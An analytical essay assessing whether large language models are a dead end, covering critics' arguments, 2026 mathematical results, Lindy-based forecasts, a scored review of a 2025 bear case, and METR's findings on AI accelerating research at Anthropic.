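Ilya Sutskever's view is closer to a change of emphasis than a rejection of large language models. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". This assumes that new ideas now add more than scaling up the existing recipe further. OpenAI's pre-training loss fell much faster in 2026, but nobody outside the company knows how much of that came from ideas and how much from scale, so it doesn't show whether the assumption is right. Even if it is, the new ideas could be improvements to language models.

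François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI test, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If so, a model that does well after training on trillions of words has shown skill, but not necessarily intelligence. Each ARC-AGI puzzle therefore gives only a few examples of a rule the solver must work out. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, replies that OpenAI's o3 could solve such puzzles from fewer than four examples, though at great expense.

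The gap in learning efficiency is still large. Florida requires learner drivers to log 50 supervised hours, which is about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because a learner has already spent years watching the world. Waymo's system also isn't a language model. Carlini argues that inefficiency won't stop progress as long as there is enough data. That answers the objection if the goal is useful software, but not if the goal includes learning as quickly as people do.

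Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks perform badly on unfamiliar cases and also need explicit symbols and rules. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, makes a related argument in Transformer. Cao compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but still has holes, and concludes that language models alone can't produce truly new ideas. Cao's start-up combines them with symbolic methods. It cites a strong, light, butterfly-like lattice that its system designed, but Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when two journalists asked it to.

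AI's mathematical results in 2026 are the strongest evidence against Cao's conclusion. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

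These results are new knowledge by any ordinary standard. They don't show that a model can choose which problems are worth solving, since people had chosen both problems long before. Marcus could also be partly right about method. A language model that writes programs and runs them already has a symbolic component, so the two approaches may be merging.

### Learning after training

Developers freeze a model's weights when training ends. The model can still use what is in its current conversation or files, but doing so doesn't change the weights. A person who spends two years at a company learns thousands of connected details that nobody has written down, and critics doubt that notes can give a model the same knowledge.

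The argument depends on two assumptions, that notes are a poor substitute for learning and that no practical method can update the weights during use. The second is only about current practice. Fine-tuning already changes a finished model's weights, but the new training can damage old skills. Someone who finds a practical way to prevent this could keep the rest of the method.

The best evidence against the first assumption is that time horizons rose from about an hour to 27 hours while models' weights stayed frozen. But METR measures horizons against skilled people who are new to the project, so its figures leave out the accumulated knowledge that critics consider most important. A better test would give a model and a new employee the same six months of work, then compare how much each improved.

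### The difficulty of naming an upper limit

Carlini, a security researcher who joined Anthropic shortly after writing the essay, used to think language models were toys. Physics explains why no tower or hot-air balloon can reach the Moon, but Carlini knows of no such law for language models. People have instead proposed limits that models then at least partly passed:

| Proposed limit | What happened |
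|---|---|
| Models can't learn from a few examples | o3 solved ARC-AGI puzzles that way |
| Models can't exceed the quality of their training data | Models trained on games by weak chess players played better than any of those games |
| Models can't reason beyond a fixed number of steps | Writing out intermediate steps lets them continue |
| Models can't produce new knowledge | Carlini left this open; the 2026 mathematics passed it |

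Carlini asks anyone who believes in a limit to write down, in advance, a result that would change their mind. This prevents people from moving the limit each time a model passes it, but it helps only if the result comes well before the goal. A reader of *A Bear Case* complained that the results Ruthenis would accept, such as a model that made human decision-makers superfluous, already amounted to general intelligence. Another reader defended demanding tests because people have often been wrong about which tasks require general intelligence, with chess as the classic example.

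A list of predicted limits that turned out to be wrong doesn't prove that no limit exists. Carlini still expects something fundamental to stop exponential growth, though he doesn't know what. In March 2025, he considered both general intelligence within three years and a five-year plateau possible.

### If language models need a successor

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that human-like intelligence could arrive soon even if the critics are right that it needs a new paradigm. He again applies Lindy's law. If the last idea of a given size is $s$ years old, the law gives a chance of $t/(s+t)$ that another of that size arrives within $t$ years.

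The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important idea is nine years, with a 25% chance that one arrives within three. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance of arrival within about five years. Many people who expect language models to succeed on their own also expect that to take about five years.

The answer depends heavily on how big an idea the successor needs. Alexander's list of landmarks allows a wide range:

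| Idea as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

The calculation also assumes that one new idea is enough. If ideas arrive at a constant but unknown rate, the chance of two within a given time is the square of the chance of one, so the chance of two ideas as big as the transformer within three years is only about 6%.

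A new idea also takes time to become useful. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that laboratories already have the chips to scale a new method quickly. But some rival methods are short of data rather than chips. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. To improve them, start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. With another five-year delay, the chance of a finished product would reach 25% after eight years instead of three.

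Alexander also predicts that if scaling stops working, laboratories will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, find one that works, and carry on from the same level. This roughly matches what happened when reasoning models ended the flat period after GPT-4, but not what happened with neural networks after 1969, when it took more than a decade before researchers had a working rule for training several layers.

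### Scoring the bear case

Ruthenis published *A Bear Case* on March 5, 2025, a week after GPT-4.5 came out, and called it a baseline prediction without full commitment. Most of its claims were specific enough to check:

| Prediction | What happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 | It gained 12.4 points on Epoch AI's index, compared with 11.4, and took five months instead of 23 | Probably wrong |
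| A model will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Models tested in 2026 still had plenty of room to improve on it | Too optimistic about AI |
| RL won't carry over much to work that is hard to check | Results are mixed, with some progress on designing AI evaluations | Undecided |
| Reports of AI innovating on its own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Outside mathematicians confirmed the result on Erdős's conjecture | Wrong in mathematics |
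| Other views of AI will lose most of their plausibility by the end of 2025 | By then, the longest time horizon had risen from about one hour to about five | Wrong |
| Language models won't lead to general intelligence | No deadline has passed | Open |

The two improvements in the GPT-5 comparison differ by one point on an index with arbitrary units, so the comparison can't show which was larger. It also doesn't test the argument behind Ruthenis's prediction. Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to combine OpenAI's existing models instead of being a hundred times larger than GPT-4, and expected even models that large to bring only subtle improvements. OpenAI did combine several models under the GPT-5 name, so GPT-5 provides little evidence about what extreme scaling would have achieved.

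Ruthenis also thought that longer reasoning probably wouldn't lead to maths "being solved", but that if it did, the other predictions might no longer hold. AI hasn't solved mathematics as a whole, but it has settled problems that experts had worked on for generations. Ruthenis didn't define "solved", so whether this exception applies is a matter of judgement. Naming a particular conjecture and a date would have made it clearer.

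### The reception of GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators thought progress had stalled. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and The New Yorker published Cal Newport's article *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Many users were judging the default model chosen by a faulty router, but their expectations also affected how they judged it. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index but only 7 points more than o1, which had been out for eight months, so regular users had already received most of the improvement through earlier releases.

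Later models contradicted the claim of a general plateau. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, and its whole uncertainty range (151.5 to 158.4, according to Epoch AI) was above GPT-5's score of 150.0. Fable 5 reached 161.0 the following June, 11 points above GPT-5 after ten months. That is about 13 points a year, close to the usual pace for reasoning models. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026 was five times GPT-5's and twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out.

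Someone who said in August 2025 that OpenAI's pre-training had stalled would have been right, because the company's pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The mistake was to conclude that language models as a whole had stalled.

*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted more precisely that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast also covers 2027.

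### METR's investigation at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the findings in detail.

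METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

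The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The index is also becoming saturated.

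Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, saying the information could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the claims that matter most here. METR took no money for the work, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work.

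The public data also fit other explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the graph and finds that a one-time jump with the Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, matches the points quite well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, compares the change with an earlier one at OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have received the same boost from RL a year later. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed at first. It credits AI with most of the acceleration now, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this conclusion.

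The explanation matters for what happens next. A late boost from RL would happen only once, while help from AI could grow as the models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help a doubled pace requires. Capability depends on better algorithms as well as training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the output of research grows as

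$$\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{experiment compute}}$$

Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour if experiment compute stays the same. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. That is close to Cotra's figure, but the match could be a coincidence, since Cotra's figure depends on a very simple model.

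Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the findings make it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. AI has already sped up research without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments. This rules out the strictest theories of such a bottleneck, but one could still appear later. Some of the best new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, which would tie progress to bigger training runs.

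METR's evidence rules out a current plateau on the tasks it measured, but it doesn't rule out a future one, because an S-shaped curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement.

### The AI100 panel's view

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its third report five days after METR published its assessment. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the conclusions of the study's 12-person panel, which included Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks new high-quality data is now running short and the computing power for frontier models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving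 models more time to reason.

METR measured one company's recent pace using internal data, while the panel judged the whole field's inputs and finances over five years. They partly agree, because METR also found that something other than faster growth in compute caused the acceleration. They disagree about how soon a shortage of inputs will slow progress.

The panel's evidence on that point was already ageing, and the panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Twelve days later, OpenAI published the loss figures that suggest a shortage of text had not yet stopped its progress.

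The panel's economic argument is stronger. The panel writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", because the gains don't show up in economic statistics or companies' returns, even though investment in chips and data centres has surpassed that of earlier booms. Laboratories could run out of investors before they reach any technical limit.

### The answers to the five questions

Researchers disagree about which component limits language models. The shortage of text is a problem with the training data, unreliable rewards are a problem with the checkers, and the inability to keep learning comes from freezing the weights. Developers could replace any of these and still have a language model. LeCun and Cao think the limit is in the core of the method, but neither the studies of world models nor the mathematical results show whether they are right.

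*Is there an untried remedy?* Yes, researchers clearly haven't exhausted ways to update weights during use, build better checkers or train on video. OpenAI has also hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. No one knows how many of these remedies will work.

*Does the programme still produce new results?* It clearly does in mathematics and programming, but this is less certain in work that depends on judgement. Ruthenis argued that developers were only patching a failing method with ever more elaborate software around the models and ever more expensive RL. That was a reasonable reading of early 2025, but the method settled famous conjectures a year later, which would be unlikely if it were failing.

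*Does a rival win at equal inputs?* No rival has won so far, but none has been tested at equal inputs. Several have raised about a billion dollars each, including LeCun's AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, where the former DeepMind researcher David Silver wants to build AI through reinforcement learning without human data. The leading laboratories spend far more than that on language models, so the lack of a winner is only weak evidence against the rivals.

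*Does each gain require more resources than the last?* Each gain clearly requires more training compute. Cotra estimates that twice the progress takes ten times the research labour, which is five times the labour per gain. People disagree about whether anyone will keep paying for this. Carlini compares AI with the Moon programme. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in seven years, then halved in the next five. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, because the government no longer wanted to pay for the rockets, even though they had worked.

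So language models are not a dead end for useful software. They probably aren't one for automated research either, if METR is right that they already cause most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Whether they are one for human-like general intelligence is an open question. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer. But if language models can automate enough research, they might help find those ideas, and their own limits would then matter much less.
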